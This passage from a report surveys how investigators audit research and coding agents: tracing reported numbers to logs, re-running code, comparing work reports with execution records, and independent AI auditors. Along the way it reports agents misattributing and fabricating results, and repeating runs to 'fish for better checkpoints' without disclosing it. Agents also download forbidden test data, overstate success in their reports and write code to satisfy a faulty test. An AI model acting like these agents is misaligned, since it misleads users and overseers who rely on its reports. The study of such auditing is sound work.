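Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors. The annotators traced 158 of the remaining 211 to the right result. Another 47 appeared in the agent's files only as the value of something else, and 6 did not appear at all. The researchers had oversampled numbers that an automatic checker approved. After correcting for this, they estimate that 81 percent of unsupported numbers were misattributed rather than absent.

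| What the paper reported | Where the number appeared in the files |
|---|---|
| A fidelity (closeness to the intended quantum state) of 0.9992 for the new method | The fidelity of the older method it was competing with |
| An error of 0.045 for the new method | A standard deviation of 0.0453 from a different run |
| An error of 0.144 for a control that used raw input | The error of a version that did not use raw input |
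| A multiplier of 1.57 for the number of quantum operations | A timer reading of 1.57 seconds |

The match between 1.57 and the timer reading is probably a coincidence, since the agent is unlikely to have copied a duration and called it a multiplier. More likely, it got the number from somewhere else or made it up. Such coincidences are common. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues created deliberately wrong values by adding seven to the last digit of each number, 88 percent of these also matched something in the agent's files. An invented number would therefore usually be "present" too, and the annotators could have labeled it as coming from the wrong source, which weakens the estimate.

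The content of the matching entries is better evidence for misattribution. The annotators found only a few matches to unrelated lines such as timers, and the other patterns involved a related result, such as the same measure for the competing method. Misattribution explains those cases well, but the figure of four in five is less certain than it looks.

The 6 missing numbers do not establish fabrication either. Some were quoted from earlier literature, some seemed to be calculations the agent made while writing and never saved, and some had no identifiable source.

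Crediting a new method with its competitor's score misleads readers as badly as inventing the score, and the Bell Labs committee treated Schön's repeated mislabeling of data as misconduct. Alfaqeeh and colleagues are therefore too lenient in treating misattribution as a matter of poor record-keeping and only fabrication as a matter of intent. The distinction is still useful to an investigator, who can trace a misattributed number to its source and compare that source with the paper.

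### Tracing a number step by step

Checking thousands of numbers by hand would take too long, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program to do part of the work. Because it follows fixed rules and uses no AI model, anyone can rerun it and get the same answer.

1. *Collect the claims.* The program extracts every number in the paper that has a decimal point, a percent sign or a scientific exponent. It ignores whole numbers, which are mostly counts and years, and numbers with only one significant digit, which match too many things. It stores each claim with its context, meaning the 160 characters around it or, in a table, the row label, column header and caption.
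2. *Collect the evidence.* The program reads result files and logs, and stores each number with its own context, such as its label and the name of the file. It excludes the paper, the agent's notes and its code, because a number that the agent typed there is not evidence that an experiment produced it. It also sets aside bulk data such as very long lists.
3. *Match the values.* An entry matches a claim if it rounds to the same number at the precision the paper uses. For percentages, 0.0804 also matches 8.04 percent.
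4. *Score the context.* The program measures how many words the claim and the entry share, and keeps the entry with the highest score.
5. *Try decoys.* The program repeats the search with up to ten slightly different values to see whether a wrong number would have scored just as well.

The context score is:

s = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

Here C is the set of meaningful words around the claim and E is the set around the entry. |C ∩ E| is the number of words they share, and |C ∪ E| is the number of different words in the two sets combined. Suppose C has 12 words and E has 5. If they share 4, the combined set has 13 words and the score is 4 / (√13 × √12), or 0.32. If they share only 1, the combined set has 16 words and the score is 1 / (√16 × √12), or 0.07. The program requires a score of at least 0.12.

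The decoys guard against coincidence. If *n* of the ten decoys score at least as well as the real number, the program calculates:

p = (1 + n) / 11

It requires p to be at most 0.1. With no successful decoys p is 1/11 (0.09), and with one it is 2/11 (0.18), so the real number has to beat every decoy.

Each claim then receives one of three verdicts. It is "certified" if it passes both tests, "unattributed" if the number is in the files but fails at least one test, and "untraced" if no entry outside the bulk data matches.

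One paper in the benchmark reported that half-chain entropy rose to 0.8749 bits. Two entries in the files matched, and the better one was 0.87487, labeled "half_chain_entropy_bits", with a context score of 0.38. The decoys ran from 0.8739 to 0.8759 in steps of 0.0002, leaving out the real value, and none scored as high. The program certified the claim, and the human annotators agreed that it was traceable.

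Another paper reported a result of 0.1000 for an encoder, which turns sensor readings into a more compact form. This number matched 24 entries, so a simple search would have accepted it. The best match was a training setting, with a context score of 0.11. The program left the claim unattributed, and the annotators also concluded that the number came from the wrong source. But the score was only 0.01 below the threshold, and one more shared word could have put it over. The researchers had fixed the threshold before labeling any claims, so they did not choose it to get this case right.

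### How far to trust the checker

The table compares three ways of checking the 211 hand-labeled numbers. In the third, Claude Opus 5.5 read each claim alongside the three best-matching entries and decided whether they supported it.

| Method | Supported numbers accepted (of 158) | Unsupported numbers accepted (of 53) |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the value anywhere in the files | 100% | 94% |
| Checker with context score and decoys | 49% | 13% |
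| Claude Opus 5.5 as verifier | 95% | 36% |

Finding a number somewhere in an agent's folder is therefore very weak evidence by itself that the paper reports it correctly, even if a search for "0.1000", for example, returns 24 hits.

Certification is much stronger evidence. The annotators judged 78 of the 85 certified numbers traceable (92 percent), including 27 of 29 in submissions that the researchers had set aside until the rules were final. But certification covers only the link between a number and a recorded result, so the checker can certify a number even if the experiment had a bug or someone falsified the results file.

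Failure to certify a number proves very little. After correction for the sampling, 57 percent of the uncertified numbers in the set-aside submissions were traceable, as were 72 percent in the submissions used for development. Treating "not certified" as "false" would wrongly accuse the agent more often than not. The researchers looked at 37 traceable numbers that the checker had missed:

- For 13, the checker found the right entry but the context score was slightly too low, typically because the sentence contained several numbers.
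- For 6, the decoys matched equally well, as happens in large tables of similar results.
- For 18, the checker preferred a different entry, often a line in a log.

Two of the paper's authors did the labeling. They agreed on 94 percent of the 48 numbers they both labeled, after the first had revised four labels that broke the written rules. When the first annotator relabeled 20 earlier numbers without seeing the original answers, a quarter of the labels changed, all to "wrong source", so the true share of misattributed numbers may be somewhat higher than reported.

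The checker and the AI verifier work best together. Among 129 numbers that the researchers had not used to adjust any method, both accepted 52, and 51 of those were traceable. An investigator could set such numbers aside as probably sound and focus on the rest. Agents could also make tracing easier by inserting numbers into the paper directly from the results files instead of retyping them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues think this would have prevented most of the misattributions they saw.

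Comparing whole agents this way is riskier. The researchers ran the checker on 99 submissions containing 14,577 numbers. On average, it certified 76 percent of the numbers in a paper by GPT-6 Astra, 63 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and between 8 and 17 percent for each of the other seven agents. They conclude that the first two agents report more traceable numbers, because in the labeled sample the checker recognized about half of the traceable numbers both for GPT-5.6 Sol and for the other agents combined. But they had aimed to draw about 40 percent of each paper's sample from certified numbers, which makes these two rates more similar regardless of what the agents did. Some of the gap in certification rates could reflect clearer labels in the first two agents' files.

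### Two judges with different pass rates

The judge in *Into the Unknown* graded work by an agent that ran on the same model, and language models can recognize and favor their own writing. Lee and colleagues compared the judge's answers with those of the scientists who had proposed the follow-ups. The judge agreed with all 41 of the experts' criticisms about whether a paper had achieved its goal, and with 83 percent of their criticisms about major weaknesses, counting only those its questions covered. But the experts did not assess any papers by GPT-6 Astra and were asked about scientific merit, so this agreement is weak evidence of how well the judge traced numbers to logs.

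Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the submissions using the same questions. It passed 12 on integrity, while the original judge, GPT-6 Astra, had passed six. Claude passed seven that GPT-6 Astra had failed and failed one that GPT-6 Astra had passed.

| Maker of the agent's model | Integrity questions failed, GPT-6 Astra judging | Integrity questions failed, Claude Opus 5.5 judging |
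|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download | 27.6% | 23.9% |

Both judges ranked the three groups in the same order, and the checker, which uses no AI model, also scored OpenAI's agents highest. Self-preference is therefore unlikely to explain why GPT-6 Astra's submissions did so well. Claude Opus 5.5 was most lenient toward agents built on models from its own maker, Anthropic, but with only 30 submissions the difference could be chance. The two judges worked in different harnesses with different access to the files, so their disagreement may not be due only to the models.

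Some of the disagreement may also be random. Alfaqeeh and colleagues argue against this because Claude Opus 5.5 gave consistent answers when it regraded submissions, but they tested this on only four submissions. Lee and colleagues had both models grade each of 52 submissions four times. GPT-6 Astra reached the same integrity verdict every time for 86.5 percent of them, and Claude Opus 5.5 for only 69.2 percent. Even when a judge is consistent on most questions, a single wrong answer can change its verdict on a paper. But random variation alone would probably not produce a split as uneven as seven to one.

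Nobody has checked by hand which judge was right where they disagreed. An institution that uses an LLM judge to screen agents' papers should therefore check the specific contradiction the judge reports. For example, a person can verify in a minute that a paper reports 400 rounds and the log shows 320, whichever model was used as the judge.

### Genuine numbers, selectively reported

An agent can mislead readers even if every number in its paper traces to the right run. Suppose a useless method scores 71 percent on average, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point between runs. The best of ten runs will then score about 72.5 percent on average. If the agent reports only that run, the number is real and the checker may certify it, but the apparent improvement comes only from selecting the highest score.

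The research group Epoch AI found two agents doing this in InnovationEval, a test of whether AI can invent new machine learning techniques. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each received 3,000 hours of processor time to find a better way of improving a language model after its initial training (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The researchers compared the agents' results with a technique humans had recently published.

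Neither agent made much progress, and both began repeating almost identical training runs. Their transcripts show that they recognized this would inflate their scores. Claude Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. It mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and only for some of the measures. GPT-5.6 Sol did not mention its repeats in its write-up.

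Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human technique's gain on a generous reading, and 15 percent after the researchers excluded the selected scores and accounted for the method's slower training. Owen and Bye are unsure whether the agents were cheating intentionally, confused or behaving incoherently.

Selection can also be part of an agent's design. The two systems that Luo and colleagues studied, The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory, score their own experiments and choose which to pursue or report. The researchers gave this selection step five experiments whose rankings in training, validation and testing all agreed, then reversed the test scores so that the weakest experiment appeared to do best on the test data. The AI Scientist v2 never chose the weakest experiment before the change, but chose it in 49 percent of 200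 trials afterwards. Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1 to 10 percent. A lab could run such a system without realizing that it selects results by their test scores.

The investigator also has to work forward from a complete list of runs, such as the computing cluster's list of jobs, because tracing a single number backward will not reveal any of this. The next step is to group the runs with nearly identical settings and check whether the paper reports the whole group or only its best run. In the first of these studies, access to the logs and code raised the share of such cases that the LLM judge caught from 32 to 67 percent.

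The log can also show where an idea came from. Owen and Bye tested GPT-6 Astra on the same task, although its training data had probably included the human technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). The agent achieved the highest score with a method derived from a partial copy of SDPO, which its write-up never mentioned. A person who did this knowingly could face a plagiarism charge under the federal definition. The log shows that the agent had searched the starting code for "SDPO" while it was working.

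## Re-running the work and calling on other witnesses

Tracing a number to a results file establishes little if the file is false. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, tested this on scientific reports, using the output of a fresh run as the correct answer. A program that traced each number to its source flagged all 49 reports that disagreed with their own results file or log, but none of the 25 in which the report, file and log all gave the same wrong result.

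To catch a case like that, an investigator needs evidence from outside the agent's files. In a human case, the investigator might interview collaborators and ask another laboratory to repeat the experiment. Repetition is much easier when the whole experiment is software, because anyone with the code, data and computing environment can run it again. The investigator may also be able to restart the agent from a saved state. Instead of collaborators, the investigator can turn to other AI systems, computer logs and the people who supervised the work.

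### Running the code behind 144 papers

*FABSCORE*, by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, used a coding agent to check 144 papers by AI systems. The agent treats every numerical result in a paper's tables and results sections as a claim, along with the figure labels. It then reads the code and saved logs for anything that contradicts each claim. If that doesn't settle a claim, it runs the experiment and compares the output with the paper. Each claim receives one of six verdicts, and the table combines two of them.

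| Verdict | Meaning | Share of 6,978 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | The code, the logs or a re-run support the claim | 50.0% |
| No code files, or insufficient evidence | Nobody can check the claim from the available material | 28.8% |
| Data fabrication | The code uses different data from those in the paper | 1.4% |
| Experiment fabrication | The code carries out a different procedure | 16.8% |
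| Result fabrication | The number differs from the logged or re-run result | 3.0% |

The three kinds of fabrication add up to 21.2 percent of claims, but Chen and colleagues count any contradiction between a paper and its code or results as fabrication, including a wrong formula or an ordinary bug. Their breakdown of causes implies that about 590 of the 1,479 "fabricated" claims involved invented data, or simulated or hardcoded values in place of part of the experiment. That is about 8 percent of all claims, which is a better estimate of how often the agents made something up.

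The sample included 54 papers from Agents4Science 2025, a conference for research with AI systems as the main authors. The researchers found at least one fabrication in 59.3 percent of the 27 accepted papers and 81.5 percent of the 27 rejected ones. The combined rate of 70.4 percent doesn't describe all submissions, because they chose equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers. They found fabrications in only 10 percent of the 30 papers by FARS, the newest system they tested.

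Human experts reviewed the fabrications that the checker had found in 30 of the papers and confirmed 142 of 144 (98.6 percent). These results came from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. With OpenAI's Codex instead, the experts confirmed 270 of 337 (80.1 percent). Nobody searched the papers for fabrications that the checker had missed, but the Codex result suggests there were many. If both agents divided the papers into claims in roughly the same way, Claude Code found at most about half of the real fabrications, and the true rate could be well above 21 percent.

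Most of the evidence came from reading the files rather than running anything. Re-runs that gave a different number provided the evidence for only about 21 of the 1,479 fabrications, while about 177 reported values conflicted with logs or results the agent had already saved.

### When a re-run gives a different number

Two honest runs with different seeds can give different results. Suppose an agent's paper reports an accuracy of 72.1 percent from one run and doesn't give the seed. An investigator runs the code with five seeds:

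| Seed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70.2% | 71.5% | 71.0% | 72.3% | 70.0% |

The runs average 71.0 percent, with a standard deviation of about 0.9 points. The reported 72.1 percent matches none of the runs but is within their range, so there is no reason to doubt it. An investigator who tried only seed 5 would have seen a two-point shortfall and might have become suspicious. Chance would be a very poor explanation for a reported accuracy of 78 percent, which is seven points above the average.

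The comparison also depends on whether the paper reports a single run or an average. Ten-seed averages vary by only about 0.3 points here, much less than single runs, so a ten-seed average of 72.1 percent would deserve a closer look. If the agent recorded its seed, the investigator should use it and expect a much closer match, although different processors or software versions can still change the result.

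Missing files are another common reason why a re-run gives a different score from the published one. *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an auditing system called ReAgent, which reads an agent's code and then tries to run it. In one case, the audited paper reported an image quality score of 32.24 and ReAgent obtained 30.66. The file that should have contained the trained model was a web page, so ReAgent could run only the final evaluation and not the seven-seed procedure behind the published score. ReAgent was right to label the result "Blocked" instead of "Mismatched", because the run had not tested the claim.

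Missing materials limit what re-running can achieve. Shen and colleagues started with 188 projects by one automated research system and had to exclude 92, including 79 that lacked a data set or trained model.

A failed re-run can also be the auditor's fault. Codex, which Shen and colleagues tested for comparison, used a simplified version of one experiment to save computing power and wrongly concluded that nobody could verify the improvement. ReAgent ran the full evaluation and got the published score. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) mentions a reproduction project at ICML that claimed a paper's result was wrong, then withdrew the claim after finding that it had compared running times in different units.

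Dong and colleagues had an AI agent check 133 tables and figures from 36 papers accepted at the STAI-X conference. Of the 85 checks that did not succeed, 68 gave no reason to ask the authors for a clarification or repair. An investigator should therefore find out why a re-run failed before treating the failure as evidence against anyone.

### When a re-run gives the same number

A matching re-run shows that the code produces the reported number, but the code may not carry out the experiment described in the paper. *Beyond Execution* (2026) uses the term "methodological hallucinations" for experiments that run without errors but silently depart from the planned method.

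Of the 96 projects that Shen and colleagues could audit, 33 reproduced their reported numbers, but in 8 of those the code still did not match the paper. Checking the code separately is therefore essential. ReAgent's code-reading stage caught seven of the eight, though the published accuracy figures imply that it flagged 39 of the 96 projects in total, 16 of them wrongly.

A re-run can reproduce a meaningless number, as an extreme case from Agents4Science shows. Submission 220 reported a success rate of 85.5 percent for its method, with a spread of 4.5 points. According to Chen and colleagues, the evaluation script started from a fixed success rate of 0.85 and added random noise, so anyone who ran it would get about 85 percent.

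An investigator can easily expose such a script by changing something that should affect the score. If the investigator replaces the trained model with an untrained one, a genuine evaluation should give a much worse score, but this script would still give about 85 percent. Dong and colleagues point out that a script can recreate a table by reading numbers the authors saved earlier, so the investigator should also move any saved results out of the folder before running it.

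Agents4Science's *Audit Summary* for another submission, number 213, on investment decisions for office buildings, marked the work as reproducible but rated the code a high risk. One reason was an ordinary bug in how the program evaluated its decisions, and re-running the code would reproduce that bug.

### Restarting the agent and auditing its history

Some systems save the whole state of a project as they go, so an investigator can return to an earlier point and let the agent continue from there. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, did this with their own system, which works in rounds and saves a checkpoint after each step. During a project on predicting the effects of protein mutations, the agent had downloaded test data that the researchers had told it to avoid. They traced the download to a particular round, restored the state from the end of round 5, blocked access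 to the data and had the agent redo the work from round 6.

Restarting an agent is a good way to repair a project, but it gives weaker evidence about the original run. Language models' outputs are partly random, so a restarted agent may take a different path. If it downloads the forbidden data in eight of ten restarts under the original conditions, the first download was probably not a fluke. The log is still evidence of the first download even if no restart repeats it.

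Queen and colleagues also tested whether well-organized records make errors easier to find. They used three systems that had worked on classifying variable stars: DiscoveryAgent, another research agent called Kosmos, and a general coding agent. They took 50 claims from each system's final reports and altered 25 of them to make the results look better, repeating this with five different selections of claims. AI auditors then had to identify the false claims and cite evidence from the records.

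| System | What the auditor received besides the report | F1 score from the report alone |
|---|---|---|
| DiscoveryAgent | Linked checkpoints with each question, the resulting report and the code | 0.27 |
| Kosmos | 50 folders of notebooks, transcripts and output files | 0.14 |
| Coding agent | One large folder of logs, code, data and results | 0.32 |

The strongest auditor reached an F1 score of 0.965 with DiscoveryAgent's records. It did worse with the records of the other two systems, and weaker auditors fell further behind. An auditor that flagged all 50 claims without reading anything would score 0.67, so the auditors that saw only the report must have missed most of the false claims.

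Auditors missed some errors because the records were poorly organized. One altered claim gave the share of stars with measurements in a certain color band as 58.7 percent instead of 44.3 percent. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the relevant summary in Kosmos's records pointed to another file that contained the true value. In the coding agent's report, the researchers deleted a warning that the agent had used the same data both to choose a model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed the deletion because the evidence was scattered across several experiments.

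These results support keeping linked records, but the authors designed the system that performed best and chose the errors. Each system's report also contained different claims, although the advantage remained when the authors accounted for the type and difficulty of the errors. The false claims contradicted correct records, so the test does not show how well an auditor would do if the records were false too.

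### How independent an AI auditor is

An AI auditor is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the agent it is checking. A fresh copy of the same model hasn't seen the agent's conversation, but it has the same training and may overlook the same things. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by fresh copies of that model found 42.7 percent of the errors, while one review by a fresh copy and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 56.7 percent.

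The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a stronger reviewer. Still, two sessions with the same model shared 52 to 62 percent of the errors they found, compared with 37 to 46 percent for two sessions with different models. Starting a new conversation made little difference by itself. Song matched the reviews to the planted errors automatically and did not check the matches by hand.

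Dong compared how Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and a model from another company checked scientific code that Haiku had written. Each model read every program eight times.

| Auditor | Faulty programs flagged | Correct programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 18% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra | 73% | 36% |

The outside model caught far more faults than the model that wrote the code, but it also raised twice as many false alarms. It was about twice as likely to flag a faulty program as a correct one, compared with 1.4 times for the model that wrote the code. The two models ran with different settings, some of the "faulty" programs may have been correct, and Dong was testing his own auditing product. Even so, if an investigator asks a copy of the agent's model to check the work, its approval is weak evidence that the work is correct.

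Which company made a model can only roughly predict what the model will miss. In *VeriLoop*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) had several models audit a project in which Claude Haiku had divided by the wrong sample size. Claude Sonnet, from the same company, missed the mistake in all six readings, while Codex and Claude Haiku itself both caught it every time.

Adding more auditors helps less than it seems to if they tend to be wrong about the same things. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured this on a text classification task. A standard formula converts *k* judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

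n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and φ = 0.391, n is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 5.1 percent of the items, whereas independent judges would almost never all be wrong on the same item. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. Choosing the best auditors may therefore make their agreement less informative.

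An outside model can also be wrong about things the agent knew. In Song's experiment, reviewers from other companies sometimes reported that real tools or features did not exist. Claude Code made the same kind of mistake when it audited code for Agents4Science. Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2025) on submission 284 called the use of "gpt-5", "o3", "o4-mini" and "gpt-4.1" a critical problem on the grounds that no such models existed, although OpenAI had released all four by then. Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2024) on submission 157 is dated a year before the conference. Such mistakes are another reason to check an AI auditor's claims before acting on them.

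### Sub-agents and computer logs

A sub-agent that did part of the work resembles a research assistant. In DiscoveryAgent, a main agent sends questions to sub-agents, which run analyses and return reports, and the system saves both. An investigator can compare a sub-agent's original report with what the main agent later wrote, as Harvard's investigators did with a research assistant's data file in the Gino case.

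The saved report is direct evidence of what the sub-agent returned, but it doesn't independently confirm that the findings were right. The sub-agent may run on the same model as the main agent, and it depends on the instructions and data it received. If the main agent gave it test data labeled as training data, the sub-agent could report its calculation accurately and still support a false result.

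Logs from the computing cluster or the model provider record only narrow facts, but they don't have a language model's blind spots. Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2025) on submission 295 describes a case where they would help. According to the paper, GPT-4 had proposed more than 250 new catalysts and quantum-mechanical calculations had tested them. The submitted code used random numbers in place of those calculations, and it returned three prewritten catalysts if it had no access key for GPT-4.

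The code alone could not rule out that the authors had used another program and submitted the wrong one. Claude Code, which carried out the audit, recommended asking for the provider's usage records, the output files of the calculations and the Git history. This was good advice because hundreds of requests to GPT-4 should appear in the provider's records. Even if the requests were there, the investigator would still need to establish what the calculations had found.

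### The human supervisor

The person who set up the agent can explain things that no log contains, such as why they chose a data set or how they understood an ambiguous instruction. Pennock (2026) argues in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* that scientists who use these systems must oversee them carefully, disclose what the systems contributed, and answer questions about the work. Unlike an agent, a supervisor who lies can also lose their job or reputation.

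How much supervisors know firsthand varies a lot. Agents4Science's *Paper Submissions* lists separate scores for human involvement in developing the hypothesis, designing the experiment, analyzing the data and writing. The scale runs from more than 95 percent human to more than 95 percent AI. Someone who designed the experiment but left the analysis to the agent can explain the design, but can speak to the results only about as well as a co-author who received a finished data file.

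Reading the finished paper and code catches fewer errors than a supervisor might expect. Queen and colleagues gave eight people an hour to find errors that the researchers had inserted into a paper by DiscoveryAgent. The four who had only the paper and code found an average of 0.25 inserted errors each, while the four who also had the saved history and an AI auditor to question found an average of 3.5. The groups were tiny, and the test can't separate the benefit of the history from that of the auditor, but the result is a good reason not to rely on a supervisor's assurance that they looked through the code.

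Supervisors also have an interest in the result, so the timing of their statements matters. At STAI-X, authors had to declare before the check which command produced each table, how closely a re-run should match, and what they expected could not be reproduced. Like a dated plan, this stops them from choosing the tolerance after seeing the result. But when Dong and colleagues repeated some audits with blank forms, they found that the authors' answers had influenced which code the AI agent examined and whether it asked for corrections. An investigator should use a supervisor's account to work out what to run, but also run something the supervisor did not suggest.

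## Comparing the agent's report and written reasoning with the record

A supervisor usually learns what an agent did from its work report. The agent may also have written out its reasoning as it worked. Both normally exist before anyone raises a suspicion, so an investigator can compare them with the execution log before questioning the agent.

Coding agents provide the best evidence of how far an agent's report and written reasoning depart from the record. They leave the same kinds of record as research agents, and researchers have collected thousands of their sessions.

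### How much of the work a report mentions

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. The sessions, from the public SWE-chat collection, contain 355,942 tool calls. The researchers treated the agent's last message in each session as its report. They used a language model to split each report into separate claims, then matched each claim to at most one action in the log, using fixed rules where possible and a language model elsewhere.

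Their first measure, omission, is the share of logged actions that no claim matches:

omission = 1 − (actions that a claim matches) / (all actions in the log)

Average omission was 0.906 across the 5,115 sessions with a usable report and log, so the reports mentioned about one action in eleven.

This figure overstates how much the reports leave out. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. Because each claim could match only one action, even a perfect four-claim summary of 59 actions would have an omission score of at least 0.93. "I updated all seven files" would count as mentioning only one edit. Developers can also make several requests in one session, and the agent's last message may cover only the last request.

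The researchers also gave a language model only the report and asked it to list the types of action the agent had taken. Its lists matched the logs poorly, with an average F1 score of 0.20. The difference in length explains much of this low score too, because a list of four correct actions would score only 0.13 against a log of 59.

Both measures give reading a settings file the same weight as deleting a data set. An investigator can therefore infer little from an omission alone, and should ask whether the missing action would change a reader's view of the result, as nine discarded training runs would. A report that leaves out a lot is also a weak warning sign, since the omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

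### Drift toward the plan

Agents often state a plan before they start. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested whether reports describe that plan instead of what happened. They sorted every planned step, logged action and reported claim into six types, such as reading files, writing files, running commands and fetching material from the network. They then compared the sequences using the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest series of steps that appears in the same order in both, allowing for gaps:

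divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|

repair = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|

P is the plan, L the log, and R the report, and |P| and |R| are the numbers of steps in the plan and the report. Divergence measures how far the agent departed from its plan. Repair is positive when the report resembles the plan more than it resembles the log.

Suppose a research agent plans to read its instructions, download a second data set, write code and run an evaluation. It never downloads the data, but it reports that it did.

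| Record | Steps |
|---|---|
| Plan | read, fetch, write, run |
| Log | read, read, write, run, read, write, run, read, write, run |
| Report | fetch, write, run |

Three of the four planned steps appear in order in the log, so divergence is 1 − 3/4, or 0.25. All three reported steps appear in the plan but only two appear in the log, so repair is 3/3 − 2/3, or 0.33. The two true claims match 2 of the 10 logged actions, so omission is 1 − 2/10, or 0.8.

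In the 2,327 sessions with all three records, median repair was zero, so reports did not generally favor the plan. But repair rose with divergence (correlation 0.55). The researchers conclude that when agents abandon their plans, their reports shift back toward those plans.

Part of this correlation follows from the formulas. If divergence is zero, the log contains every planned step in order, so the report shares with the log everything it shares with the plan, and repair cannot be positive. More generally, repair cannot exceed divergence × |P| / |R|, so its upper limit rises as the agent departs further from its plan. The researchers adjusted for the lengths of the three sequences, but that does not remove this link. They also classified plans and reports by their wording and log entries by the tool used, which could make the plan and report look more alike than they are.

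The drift is plausible, but the study is weak evidence of how common it is. An investigator can look for it by marking every claim in the report that matches a planned step but no logged action.

### False and unsupported claims

A report can leave out most of the work and still be accurate. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) looked for wrong claims. They sampled 435 work reports, also from SWE-chat, and compared each with the conversation and tool calls that came before it. One researcher labeled the claims and another checked the labels.

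A claim counted as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what the records established. Of the reports, 162 (37.24 percent) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more. Some of these claims may have been true by luck, and calling them unfaithful does not imply that the agent meant to mislead anyone.

The researchers classified a separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were inaccurate or unsupported. The shares in the table add up to more than 100 percent because some claims belong to two categories.

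| Category | Share of claims | What the agent reported | What the records showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | A rebuilt plugin should start normally | The agent had tested it only with a stand-in for the real software, and it hung when the user tried it |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The number of pending tasks had risen from 6 to 14 | The agent had added four, which made ten |
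| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | A particular audio component was causing the silence | No test had isolated that component |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The live service was "deployed and healthy" after a fix | The health check was for an older version without the fix |

In each of these examples, the agent did real work but claimed more than it had established. Signs of work, such as saved files and passing tests, are therefore poor evidence that an agent's report is right.

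Misattribution was the rarest category here, whereas Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimated that it accounted for about four in five unsupported numbers in research agents' papers. The two studies counted different things, but how the researchers found the software cases probably also contributed to the difference. A user notices immediately when a plugin hangs, but could read a score from the wrong run many times without suspecting an error.

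Yang and colleagues also built an automatic checker, FaithDetector, using GPT-6 Astra. It receives the whole report and the records up to that point, but none of the user's later complaints. It picks out the checkable claims, looks for the four kinds of problem, and returns a verdict on each claim, with evidence and reasons. For comparison, they gave the same model the same material and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. They scored both methods on 2,356 hand-labeled claims from 409 reports.

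| Method | Accusations that were correct | Unfaithful claims found | F1 score for unfaithful claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 90.9% | 87.0% | 88.9% |
| Simple question | 78.8% | 59.7% | 67.9% |

The paper's headline figure for FaithDetector is a macro-F1 of 93.06 percent, the average of its F1 scores for unfaithful claims and for faithful ones, which are more common and easier to get right. The published rates imply that about 480 of the claims were unfaithful. FaithDetector found roughly 420 of them and raised about 40 false alarms, while the simple question found about 290 and raised about 80. In one false alarm, FaithDetector rejected a claim that an installation command had created a certain file, because the agent had not checked for the file afterwards. The human labelers had accepted the claim because the command normally creates that file.

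The results are good enough to justify checking agents' reports claim by claim. However, the researchers acknowledge that their labels may share errors with the detector, and the scores cover only claims that somebody had extracted. The choice of model may also matter. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a smaller and older model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to judge claims that their matching rules could not settle. In a sample of 99 such claims, it found support in the log for 66, while a human reader found support for only 36. One claim the human rejected was "All tests pass", from an agent that had searched the test files but never run them.

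Reporting also varies between products. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) compared final messages with command logs for 14 combinations of model and harness, with 18 runs each. It counted runs in which the agent claimed that tests passed without running any, failed to mention a destructive command, or edited files and then reported almost nothing. This happened in five runs of Google's Gemini CLI and two of Anthropic's Claude Code, but never in most combinations. Each scenario was run only three times, which is too few to rank the products reliably.

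### Reports by agents that broke the rules

Many unfaithful claims are probably mistakes. But an agent that has broken a rule has something specific to disclose, and researchers can create that situation. In *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence*, Ozer, Demir and Akbas (2026) gave 44 model versions 20 small programming tasks, each with a written specification and five automatic tests, one of which contradicted the specification. For example, one task asked for a function that recognizes palindromes regardless of spaces and punctuation, but one test required the function to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama".

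Under the instructions, the task was accepted only when all the tests passed, and the agent was not allowed to change the test file. An honest agent would write a correct function, leave the fifth test failing and tell the user why. Each version attempted every task under three levels of pressure, for 2,640 runs in total. Agents broke the rules in 1,700 of them (64 percent), almost always by writing code that gave the wrong answer required by the faulty test.

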